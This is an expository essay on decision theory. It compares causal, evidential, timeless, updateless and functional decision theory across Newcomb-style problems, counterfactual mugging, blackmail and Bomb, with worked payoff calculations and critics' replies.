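The agent eats chocolate if it is free to choose at the time. Before the trial, a promise would give it no evidence about which soda it will get, so it would pay up to $1,000 to be bound to vanilla. Gloria eats vanilla without any promise. Yudkowsky tried this problem and Newcomb's on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's. Three took one box and one took both, and all four settled on vanilla, although one said chocolate first. The sample is small, but three of the four agreed with Gloria on both problems, which neither EDT nor CDT does.

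Yudkowsky also defends the comparison under which a TDT agent does not regret its act. If a TDT agent takes both boxes once out of curiosity, it gets the $1,000 that its theory predicted, whereas a CDT agent that takes one box out of curiosity finds a million dollars in a box it had expected to be empty. He has the CDT theorist reply that the proper test is for some force the predictor couldn't foresee to press the "one box" button, in which case the box will be empty. Each theory passes the test its own supporters choose, and Yudkowsky accepts that no experiment can settle the matter, because the theories differ about decisions that nobody made.

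He also makes a more practical complaint, based on a side bet. Suppose box B was full for 63 of the last 100 players, and a CDT agent that doesn't yet know what it will choose estimates a 63% chance that the box is full. A third button takes both boxes and bets $100, with a return of $500 if box B is full. The agent values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215 and presses the button. The predictor foresaw that the agent would take both boxes, so box B is almost certainly empty and the agent loses its $100. It could have avoided this only by knowing its decision before making it.

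Yudkowsky borrows a case from Derek Parfit to show that predictors aren't just a philosopher's invention. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert. Rescuing him will cost her $20 in food and petrol, and she will do it only if she expects him to pay her $100 when they reach town. Once he is safe, he will have no selfish reason to pay. If she can tell from his face that he is the sort of man who wouldn't pay, she will leave him behind.

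Yudkowsky concedes that this problem isn't strictly decision-determined. Some people blush more than others, and some sincerely believe they will pay when they won't. A man in the desert might therefore wish for a decision procedure that makes him believe his promise and then break it. So the strict no-regret claim doesn't cover the most realistic case in the paper, though Yudkowsky thinks that even a slight ability to read faces makes CDT's calculations wrong.

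### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posted a harder problem, *Counterfactual Mugging*, on the web forum LessWrong in March 2009. A predictor known to be honest and accurate tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about the game when she says that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

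Ex ante, the two policies are worth:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Nesov rules out the obvious reasons to pay anyway. The agent will never meet the predictor again, and it can't justify paying by supposing that a version of it in some parallel world is collecting the $10,000. It also had no advance notice, so it couldn't have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused, which would have made paying the $100 cheaper than refusing on tails.

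CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, but TDT's answer "seems undefined", according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. The article notes Yudkowsky's argument that an agent should pay if it expects to play repeatedly, but a CDT agent would do that too. Its list of posts on the problem includes Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*.

If TDT means updating on the observation before choosing, a TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. The coin doesn't depend on the agent's computation, so after the agent updates on tails, the coin lands tails in every possibility it considers, and it doesn't get the $10,000 in any of them. The agent does leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem, because the contents of box B depend on its computation.

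Such a TDT agent would pay up to $4,950 not to learn how the coin landed, or to be bound before the toss to pay on tails. Suppose the predictor asks, before revealing the result, whether she may take $100 if the coin landed tails. She has already forecast the agent's answer to this question, and she pays on heads if she forecast a yes. The agent says yes, which is worth $4,950. If she reveals the result first, the agent will refuse on tails. She will have foreseen this, so the game is worth nothing to the agent. The value of the information is therefore $0 − $4,950 = −$4,950.

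A CDT agent regards the forecast as fixed, so it refuses whether or not it knows the result. It would pay nothing to stay ignorant, although it too would pay up to $4,950 to be bound before the predictor makes her forecast.

This doesn't strictly contradict Yudkowsky's claim. He defines decision-determined problems so that the rules can refer only to decisions the agent "does definitely face" at some point. When the coin lands heads, Nesov's predictor pays according to a decision the agent never faces, so the problem is outside the class. But the restriction may exclude more than Yudkowsky wants. A committed two-boxer in the transparent Newcomb problem rarely or never faces a full box, yet Yudkowsky insists that any reflectively consistent theory would leave the $1,000 beside it. He can include that problem only by counting "take the $1,000" as the same decision whether box B is full or empty.

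Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about whether to pay. One defender of paying imagined that the coin had landed heads and the predictor had apologised, explaining that she would have handed over $10,000 but her simulation showed the agent refusing to pay on tails. The defender argued that the agent would then wish it were the kind of agent that pays, and that it should be one because heads and tails were equally likely. An opponent answered that in Nesov's problem the coin has already landed tails, so paying can't raise the agent's chance of getting anything.

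A symmetrical version of the game removes luck. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and she pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing. Paying therefore can't be criticized as a sacrifice for an outcome that didn't happen. Yet an agent that updates on the toss can still reason that paying $100 gains it nothing, because the $10,000 depends on what it would have done on the other result.

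### Dai's updateless theory

Wei Dai proposed a theory that pays in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on LessWrong in August 2009. He describes the agent's decision procedure as a program S, which receives all of the agent's memories and observations as an input X and must return an output Y.

Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X. Any program that runs S on X will then receive Y, and so will any program with a differently written routine that always gives the same answers as S. An accurate predictor's model of the agent is a routine of this kind. Dai treats the physical world as a program too, one that runs S wherever the agent has to decide. Since the agent doesn't know which world it is in, S has a list of possible world-programs and a utility function over the ways they might run. His rule is:

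choose the Y that maximises Σ_E P_Y(E) U(E)

Here E is a complete account of how all the programs run, and P_Y(E) is the probability of that account if S returns Y on input X. The probabilities come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that Dai leaves unspecified. He says that nobody knows how to handle uncertainty about mathematics, or how to translate someone's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

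The rule keeps every possible world in the calculation, even those inconsistent with the input. In the counterfactual mugging, Dai starts the agent with $100, so if it would pay, it ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it keeps its $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950, and S still counts the $10,100 after receiving the input "tails". The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate, because paying is better if it makes her more than one percentage point more likely to forecast payment.

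Dai uses an urn holding five red and five white balls to show that an agent can learn from what it observes without updating. The agent draws the balls one at a time and, before each draw, states a probability q that the ball will be red. It scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂ (1 − q) if it is white. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and half of them begin with a red ball. S receives the input "red" before its second prediction only in those 1,814,400 orders, so its response to that input affects no others. The second ball is also red in 806,400 of them, or 4/9. The average score over these orders is highest when q equals that fraction, so S answers 4/9, as it would if it had updated.

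By the same reasoning, updating on an observation x is harmless if the agent's response to x makes no difference in worlds where it doesn't observe x. Those worlds add the same amount to the value of every response, so they can't affect the ranking. Updating drops them and divides the prior probabilities of the remaining worlds by the total probability of x, and neither step changes the ranking. UDT and an updating theory can therefore disagree only if something in a world without the observation depends on how the agent would have responded to it, as the predictor's action does in Nesov's problem when the coin lands heads.

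By its own theory, a UDT agent that pays on tails doesn't regret its choice, because it ranks its acts by the prior even though it knows that it is $100 poorer and will get nothing back. One reader of Nesov's post asked why anyone should use an old prior when a current posterior is available. The usual answer is that the agent should do what it would have committed to doing before the toss. That won't persuade someone who thinks a commitment binds an agent only if the agent actually made it.

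### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai found an error in his rule and corrected it in February 2010 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. He explained the error again in 2024 in a discussion of *UDT1.01*, a later post about the theory. He had often described his agent as looking for the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, but under the rule he had written down, the agent looked only for the best output for the input it had received. He had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best mapping.

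In the counterexample, two copies of one agent can't communicate with each other. One copy receives the input "1" and the other receives "2". Each chooses A or B, and each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Under the original rule, copy 1 considers what would follow if S returned A on "1", which depends on what S returns on "2". If its mathematical intuition treats the numbers as irrelevant labels, copy 1 expects copy 2 to make the same choice, so A and B are both worth nothing. If it thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose either, A and B are both worth $5. A and B tie in both cases, and the copies break the tie in the same way because they run the same program. If they break it alphabetically, for example, both choose A and get nothing.

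The corrected version, UDT1.1, compares complete mappings:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The two mappings worth $10 are still tied, but the tie now does no harm. Both copies break it the same way, so they choose the same mapping, say A on "1" and B on "2". Each then looks up its own input, and their choices differ.

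McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the corrected rule formally. For each mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of the account E if the agent uses f. It finds the mapping f* with the highest value, and only then looks at its input X and returns f*(X). It can do the whole calculation before it observes anything, and if it remembers f*, it never has to calculate again.

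A commenter on Dai's first post had come close to this in 2009, suggesting that S should return whatever its creator would have entered for X in a giant table listing the best output for every possible input.

Dai called his case an "apparent" counterexample, and the original rule can be defended. If copy 1's mathematical intuition already predicts that S will return B on "2", copy 1 will return A, and the copies will get their money without any correction to the rule. But if the copies start without that prediction, they can't get it by comparing outputs for one input at a time. Before the copying, an agent that followed the original rule would have paid a few dollars for the instruction "A if you are copy 1, B if you are copy 2". It therefore regrets its procedure, even though nobody in the case penalises any way of thinking.

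### Good's theorem for policies

Good's theorem has a version for agents that choose complete policies. Dai supplied the idea of ranking whole mappings, and McAllister supplied the formula for their value. The derivation below and its conditions are not taken from either of them, but the main step, that an informed agent can always ignore what it has observed, is Good's.

Let a state s be everything relevant that doesn't depend on the agent's policy, such as how a coin lands, and let P(s) be its prior probability. A policy π gives an act for each possible observation. Let U(π, s) be the utility that an agent with policy π gets in state s, including anything a predictor gives it for what it would have done in other states.

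1. For an agent that will make the observation, policy π is worth EU(π) = Σ_s P(s) U(π, s).
2. An agent that won't make the observation has to do the same act in every state. Let W(a) be the expected utility of doing act a throughout.
3. For each act a, the informed agent can adopt the policy π_a, "do a whatever you observe". It then also does a in every state. If payoffs depend only on which act the agent does, or would do, in which state, then EU(π_a) = W(a).
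4. Let a* be the uninformed agent's best act. The informed agent's best policy is at least as good as π_a*, so max_π EU(π) ≥ EU(π_a*) = W(a*).

The value of the information is max_π EU(π) − W(a*), which is never negative. The same reasoning applies to being bound in advance. If a bound agent gets the same payoff as a free agent with the same policy, the free agent can choose that policy and has no reason to pay for the binding.

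In Good's proof, the agent waits for each result and then picks the best act. It can do so because the payoff after one result doesn't depend on what it would have done after another, so the best policy consists of the best act for each result. If a predictor links the results, the agent has to choose the policy as a whole and then carry it out. Good's informed agent does what is best both ex ante and interim, while an agent that follows the best policy and pays Nesov's predictor does what is best only ex ante.

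The table shows how much each kind of agent gains or loses, on average, from two pieces of information. The predictor is perfect in the mugging and 99% accurate in the transparent Newcomb problem. TDT here means the version that refuses to pay on tails.

| | Hearing the toss before answering the mugger | Seeing both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $0 | $0 |
| EDT | −$4,950 | −$979,000 |
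| TDT | −$4,950 | +$10 |
| UDT1.1 | $0 | +$10 |

The $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty. An agent that can see that the box is empty takes the $1,000 that a blindfolded one-boxer would leave behind.

The theorem depends first on a fixed prior. The agent must use the same probabilities to judge policies with and without the observation, and must still use them when it acts. Before the toss, a TDT agent would choose the policy of paying, but after learning that the coin landed tails, it ranks its acts again by its updated beliefs and refuses to pay.

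A fixed prior isn't necessarily a sensible one. Another reader of Nesov's post invented a rival predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. If the agent meets No-mega with prior probability p and Nesov's predictor with probability 1 − p, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. UDT determines what the agent should do for any value of p, but not which value it should start with. Nesov's agent hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so it must work out afterwards how likely it should have thought such games were.

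The condition on payoffs in step 3 is close to what later writers mean by a fair problem. It fails when robbers threaten the cashier just for knowing the combination, because EU(π_a) is then lower than W(a).

The agent must also be able to find a good enough policy, and the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of observations. With two acts and ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 possible combinations of answers and 2^1,024 policies. With no limit on the length of the input, there are infinitely many. To avoid losing from information, the agent only needs a policy at least as good as its best uninformed act, and it can ensure this by including in its search the policies that ignore the observation.

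But it does have to value those policies correctly, and when there is a predictor, their value depends on the mathematical intuition that Dai left unspecified. The prior becomes hard to define if the predictor replaces the coin with a digit of pi, because a perfect reasoner would never have been uncertain about the digit.

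## The claims made for functional decision theory and the critics' replies, from 2017

When Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT in 2017, they claimed without conditions that FDT agents "assign non-negative value to information" and avoid decisions they will immediately regret. They also claimed that such an agent would never want to replace its procedure, but they qualified this with "so far as we know" and restricted it to fair problems.

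They don't prove any of the three. They argue from worked examples, report that they know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival, and admit that they can't yet say formally what makes a decision theory optimal. They explain the information claim in one clause, as a side effect of the agent always acting as it would have committed itself to act. They also concede that this argument depends on another one, that FDT agents end up with more utility. They say they would "plausibly endorse" blindfolds if blindfolds were a good way of getting utility.

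Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* makes the stronger claims that LDT agents "always calculate a positive value of information" and never wish that their future selves would depart from the theory. The value can't always be positive, because an observation that wouldn't change what the agent does is worth nothing to it. For example, a UDT agent gains nothing from hearing the result of the coin toss before it answers Nesov's mugger. The tutorial also admits that a clever enough blackmailer could make an agent using the current formula surrender.

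Arbital's companion tutorial for philosophers is more guarded, and closer to what anyone has shown. It says that LDT agents prefer to remain LDT agents unless somebody penalises the algorithm itself, regardless of how it behaves. It also allows that information could hurt. An agent that gives in to blackmail might prefer not to know another player's code, because knowing it would make the blackmail work. The tutorial considers a remedy in which agents answer extortion with mutual destruction just often enough to make it unprofitable, but notes that an agent might still prefer ignorance if the remedy left it worse off than ordinary play.

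### The blindfold and the $10

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of harmful information is the transparent Newcomb problem, in which an EDT agent would buy a blindfold. The blindfold helps only if the rules change in a way they leave unstated. Drescher's predictor decides whether to fill box B based on what the agent would do on seeing it full, and a blindfold doesn't change that. Under this rule, she would nearly always leave box B empty for an EDT agent. The blindfolded agent would know this, so it would learn nothing more about the contents from its choice. It would take both boxes and average $11,000, just as it does when it can see.

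The blindfold would then be worthless. It is worth $979,000 only if the predictor forecasts what the agent will do when the agent can't see anything. Under this restated rule, sight is worth $10 to an FDT agent, as it is to a UDT agent.

The way an FDT agent handles the sight of a full box is unusual. A CDT or EDT agent updates its beliefs on what it sees. An FDT agent uses the observation to select a variable in its model, namely the output of its procedure for the input "full", and asks what would follow if that output were different. It also needs a probability, q, that it would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. Its two options on seeing the full box are then worth:

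Take only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(The $10,010 is misprinted in the paper as "$110,00".) The agent should take both boxes if box B is empty, so q should be 1, which gives $990,010 and $11,000. But taking only box B has the higher expected payoff for any q, so the agent gets this choice right even if it is unsure about the other one.

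### One output or a whole policy

Functional decision theory's formula picks one output at a time and assigns probabilities to the agent's other outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that picks complete policies, and they say that, as far as they can tell, it gives different answers only in problems with several agents. But the claim about the value of information depends on that version.

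Suppose a perfect predictor will pay an agent according to what it would say about a coin toss. She pays $10 if it would say "A" whichever way the coin lands, $6 if it would say "B" either way, and nothing if its answer would depend on the toss. An agent that can't see the coin has to give the same answer either way, so it says "A" and gets $10.

Suppose the agent now sees the coin land heads, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it would have said "A" on tails. Saying "A" is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and saying "B" is worth 0.8 × $6 = $4.80, so it says "B". If it has the matching belief when it sees tails, it says "B" then too. Its belief that it was unlikely to say "A" is therefore correct, but it gets $6, which is $4 less than it would have got without seeing the coin.

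An agent that compares all four policies chooses "A" both times and gets $10 with or without the observation, as the policy version of Good's theorem requires. The trouble arises only if the agent's model treats the two outputs as separate variables, as Yudkowsky and Soares's own graph for the transparent Newcomb problem does. Both Arbital tutorials avoid it by putting policies into the main formula.

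### Two ingredients that FDT combines

FDT differs from CDT both in what it treats as variable and in how it responds to observations. Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli's *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) offers a convenient way to keep these apart. Their graphs have one node for a decision and another for the mechanism behind it, which is the agent's decision rule. An agent might ask what follows from changing the first node or from changing the second. Whether it updates on its observations before asking is a further question, so there are four combinations:

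| What the agent treats as variable | Updates first? | On seeing box B full | On hearing "tails" from the mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does, with the forecast fixed (CDT) | Yes | Takes both | Refuses |
| What it does, with the forecast fixed | No | Takes both | Refuses |
| The output of its procedure (TDT) | Yes | Takes only B | Refuses |
| The output of its procedure (UDT, FDT with policies) | No | Takes only B | Pays |

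The CDT agent in the second row ranks complete policies by its prior. This agent never pays to avoid information, because it believes it could always ignore what it learned without affecting anyone's forecast. But it would pay up to $4,950 to be bound to pay the mugger, if the offer came before her forecast. The TDT agent in the third row recognises that the forecast depends on its procedure, but it would still pay $4,950 to avoid hearing the result of the toss. So the claim about information follows from not updating. For an agent to have no wish for a different procedure as well, it must also treat the forecast as depending on its output.

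Yudkowsky and Soares's second example, taken from Soares and Benja Fallenstein, shows how much difference not updating can make by itself. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. An EDT agent that has received the letter pays, because paying would mean that the house has no termites. It pays even if it knows itself perfectly and expects to pay.

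Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. The EDT agent then gets the letter and pays in the 90% of cases without termites. This costs it $900 on average without getting rid of any termites, so it would pay up to $900 beforehand to have its mail stopped. CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay the letter-writer. An EDT agent that ranked policies before reading its mail would also refuse, because a policy of paying is no evidence about termites.

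### Why an FDT agent seldom changes its mind

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim about immediate regret on different grounds. They consider the objection that an FDT agent in the original Newcomb problem will be almost certain that it is going to take one box, and therefore 99% certain that the opaque box is full, so it should reconsider and take both. They answer that when the agent imagines taking both, it imagines its procedure producing a different output and the forecast changing to match. Its confidence that the box is full depends on what its procedure actually outputs, so it doesn't carry that confidence over into the imagined case.

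In such problems, the value of each option doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose that option, so discovering its own choice doesn't change the ranking. In Death in Damascus, however, each tentative decision gives a CDT agent a reason to make the other one.

But the protection works only if an agent that discovers its choice learns nothing else that matters, a condition Yudkowsky and Soares don't state. The condition can fail in Egan's case, where Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Suppose an FDT agent is in Paul's position, and its model treats psychopathy as a fact that its output can't affect, as it would treat a lesion. Like a CDT agent, it presses while it thinks it is probably not a psychopath. If having pressed then convinces it that it probably is one, it immediately regrets its choice by its own theory, even though no predictor is involved.

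Arbital's tutorial for philosophers contains a possible answer. It says FDT assumes that the procedure knows its own formula, so the agent should already have taken into account whatever its own makeup reveals about it. Such an agent would know whether it was a psychopath before deciding whether to press the button. The tutorial concedes that this assumption often makes FDT a poor description of people, and lists a version for agents without such knowledge as an open problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking lesion, the agent can't tell which of two sets of preferences it has. They have some reason to call that problem contrived, but an unqualified claim about regret has to cover agents who don't know themselves well.

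### Schwarz's cases

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) began as a referee report on the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. His published objections start from cases in which the agent can see that the act FDT recommends will leave it worse off.

In one of Schwarz's cases, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin the agent. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the agent knows it will never be in such a position again. FDT tells the agent to refuse, because agents who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz doesn't see how that is relevant to someone who already has been: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

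Yudkowsky and Soares had worked through a similar case with larger sums. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a program that will otherwise do $1,000,000 of damage, and she runs it only if she forecasts that the agent will pay. An agent that pays always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. An agent that refuses loses $1,000,000 whenever she wrongly expects payment. If that happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so the FDT agent refuses. Above 0.1% it pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent would pay, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

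The same calculation weakens Schwarz's case a little. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to hand over $1 only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a million times. In 2022 a commenter on his post pointed out that an FDT agent will pay a small enough demand from a fallible blackmailer, and thought Schwarz had made a major error. He had not, because he had said only that the blackmailer was extremely reliable. As he replied, at some degree of reliability FDT still recommends accepting ruin over losing a dollar.

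In a stranger case, someone is deciding whether to have children. Parenthood would make this person miserable, but they would much rather exist miserably than not exist. They have reason to believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, there is a good chance their father would have had none, so this person would not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children.

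Suppose a childless life is worth 100, life as a parent is worth 60 and never existing is worth 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended childlessness, the agent would have had a 50% chance of never existing. Under FDT, the expected value of childlessness is then 50 and that of parenthood is 60, so the FDT agent becomes a parent and gets 60. A CDT agent treats its existence as settled, stays childless and gets 100.

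Commenters have objected that the story is impossible because not every generation could have had the same reason to reproduce, since the first ancestor would have had none. If the father's existence didn't depend on the verdict, he faced a different problem and his choice is uninformative. Schwarz replies that his agent only has reason to *believe* that the father faced the same choice. This makes the case possible but weakens it as a counterexample, since Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair only if the agent's beliefs are accurate. The payoffs in a fair problem must also depend only on what the agent does in it, but this agent's existence depends on what his father did in an earlier problem.

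Schwarz also asks how anyone can work out what would follow from a different output. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, even absurdities. An FDT agent that reasoned this way could conclude that taking two boxes would leave the second box empty, or put a million dollars in it, or put a round square in it. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by giving the agent a graph of what depends on what. All the dollar values above, and the claim that information never has negative value, depend on that graph being correct.

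### Two ways of counting winnings

FDT's defenders argue that its followers end up richer, but Schwarz doubts this. If two agents both see a full box B, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000 and the FDT agent leaves with $1,000,000. If both have received the blackmailer's demand, a CDT agent loses $1 and an FDT agent is ruined. Schwarz thinks a good test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, and he expects selfish CDT agents generally to do better on that test.

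He says the same about agents who find box B empty. Whether this is true depends on the predictor's rule. Drescher's predictor considers only what the agent would do if it saw box B full, so an FDT agent that sees the box empty takes the $1,000, as a CDT agent does. Schwarz's demon predicts whether the participant will take one box or two. An agent might then do best if it is disposed to take one box whatever it sees, and it would leave with nothing whenever the demon predicted wrongly.

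The defenders also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. A 99% accurate predictor shows a full box to 99 in 100 FDT agents and to 1 in 100 CDT agents. Schwarz grants that it makes sense to count this if the question is which agent an engineer should build, but he adds that the engineer could instead build a CDT agent with different aims. An agent that would rather be ruined than submit has ordinary causal reasons to refuse to pay, and blackmailers will leave it alone. The 2022 commenter complained that this makes it harder to distinguish an agent's goals from its strategy. Schwarz also accepts that changing the agent's aims doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, though he thinks that problem almost never comes up.

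### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised the starkest case of this kind for *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying she had predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever again predict it or learn from its example.

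Assume that the simulated agent also saw a bomb and a note. The two possible responses to the bomb then look like this:

| Response to seeing the bomb | Judged before the prediction | Judged with the bomb in view |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 1 in 10^24 chance of burning to death | Certain death |
| Take Right | Almost certain loss of $100 | Certain loss of $100 |

FDT recommends Left unless dying is at least as bad as losing about $10^26. At the $1,000,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares put on a life in their version of the desert rescue, the risk in the top row costs a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. MacAskill objects that the agent faces no risk by the time it chooses. He proposes that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the best outcome. FDT breaks this rule here, and also when it tells an agent who knows that box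 B is full to leave the $1,000 beside it.

Bomb is consistent with the claim that information never has negative value for an FDT agent. Seeing the bomb doesn't change what the agent does, so it is worth exactly zero. Most people would expect a theory that values information correctly to give it a positive value when it could save the agent's life for $100.

### Does the ex ante reply answer the objection?

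Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered this sort of case. Their agent refuses the blackmailer even after receiving the letter, and even if it knows that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly, because agents with that policy do better overall. They accept that this can mean "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations." On this view, the time to ask whether the agent should regret its choice is before the prediction, when a policy of taking Left looks excellent.

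Another reply is that the agent may be wrong about its situation. According to a LessWrong comment quoted by one of Schwarz's readers, someone who refuses to pay the blackmailer is very probably a hypothetical victim whom the blackmailer is imagining. This reply seems to suit Bomb well, since the predictor runs a simulation and an agent that takes Left hardly ever faces a real bomb. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. His answer is less convincing if a simulated agent would be equally sure. But a critic can stipulate that the agent knows it isn't the simulation, and FDT still recommends Left.

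That leaves the appeal to the earlier point of view. By its own theory, the agent in Bomb doesn't regret taking Left. It reasons that if its procedure produced "Right", it would lose $100 in almost every case, so it thinks Left was the better choice even as it burns. The claim about immediate regret therefore holds, but it is little advantage, because a CDT agent who gets $1,000 from Newcomb's predictor can also say it would do the same again.

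MacAskill and Schwarz object instead that the agent knows of another act that would give it more of what it wants. The ex ante reply doesn't deny this, but replaces the claim about regretting an act with one about regretting a policy. An agent that always follows the policy it ranks highest by its prior won't regret that policy, more or less by definition. The new claim still has some content, since EDT and TDT agents can't make it and a CDT agent would pay to be bound before the forecast. But readers would naturally take "avoid making decisions they will immediately regret" to apply after the agent has looked in the box.

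Anyone who gives this reply also has to explain why the agent should choose from the earlier point of view rather than the later one. In Bomb the predictor is long dead, so the agent may never have been able to choose a policy before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that this matters no more than it does in Newcomb's problem. They also distrust intuitions about such cases. Many people think a rescued hitchhiker should pay the driver $1,000 but would take both boxes if they saw that box B was full, although the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people picture death in the desert in one case and a pile of unclaimed money in the other, or that not paying the driver feels like a betrayal.

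Inconsistent intuitions are a reason to be careful with Bomb, but they don't show which intuition to give up. Someone could just as well conclude that paying the driver is irrational, even if it is decent. No theory satisfies both sides in the transparent Newcomb problem either. An agent that always takes the better act given what it can see will take both boxes when B is full, and before the forecast it would have paid up to $979,000 to be bound to leave the $1,000 behind. To have no use for such a binding, an agent has to leave the $1,000 behind by choice, even though it can see the money.

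## Opponents that respond to the procedure, from 2012

For any decision procedure D, we can imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to everyone except agents that use D. An agent that uses D gets nothing, whatever it does. If it learned of the mind reader in advance, it would pay almost $1,000,000 to switch to another procedure. Since D can be any procedure, every agent would regret its procedure against some possible opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and say that in such cases "no decision theory is safe".

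They also mention a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent can earn this payment through its behaviour. Suppose she is never wrong, and the agent will also meet a 99% accurate Newcomb predictor. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000,000 + $11,000 = $1,011,000, while taking one is worth $990,000. An agent that chooses a single policy for both encounters will therefore take both boxes, without needing a different procedure. A D agent, however, can't change how its opponent treats it by behaving differently.

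### Two puzzles about a simulated agent

In May 2012 the pseudonymous LessWrong user drnickbone argued that an opponent can do similar damage while apparently responding only to choices. His post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, contains two puzzles. In each, a truthful predictor has simulated a TDT agent, whether or not the agent she faces uses TDT.

The first puzzle uses Newcomb's boxes, with $1,000 in box A. The predictor announces that she has simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. She put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both. A TDT agent knows that its output matches the simulated agent's, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. Any other agent can follow that reasoning, conclude that box B is full and take both boxes. If the predictor puts nearly $1,000,000 in box A, the other agents get almost twice as much as the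 TDT agent.

In the second puzzle, the agent may take one of ten boxes. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent and put $1,000,000 in the box that agent was least likely to take, using the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The least likely of ten boxes can't have a probability above 10%, so a TDT agent has at most a 10% chance of winning. It gets this chance by choosing all ten boxes with equal probability. The boxes then tie and the money goes in box 1, so any other agent that works this out takes box 1 and wins.

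| Average payoff | TDT | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's boxes, simulated TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Ten boxes, simulated TDT agent | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The first puzzle is a problem only for theories that recommend one box. If the predictor simulated a CDT agent instead, that agent would take both boxes, box B would be empty, and nobody could get more than $1,000. A ten-box puzzle with a simulated CDT agent is worse for CDT, which has no stable answer to it, just as it has none in Death in Damascus.

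drnickbone asked whether a TDT agent that expected these puzzles would want to turn itself into a CDT agent. This would be embarrassing, because TDT's main selling point was that its followers never need to rewrite themselves. One reply was that the simulated agent would rewrite itself too, take both boxes and so leave box B empty. That is correct if the predictor simulates the agent's whole history, including its chance to switch. But if she simulates only a TDT agent hearing the announcement, an agent that switched the day before would gain $1,000 in the first puzzle and $900,000 in the second.

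Still, a TDT agent has no reason to regret its choice. As one commenter pointed out, if Newcomb's predictor also gave every CDT agent $1 billion for turning up, a TDT agent couldn't win the most money, but it should still leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

### Can the agent tell that it isn't the simulation?

Several readers thought the first puzzle was the mind reader in disguise. Every agent except a TDT agent knows that the simulation isn't of them, and a TDT agent lacks this information because of what it is rather than anything it decides. One reader imagined TDT-prime, an agent that differs only trivially from TDT. If TDT-prime knows about the difference, it can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

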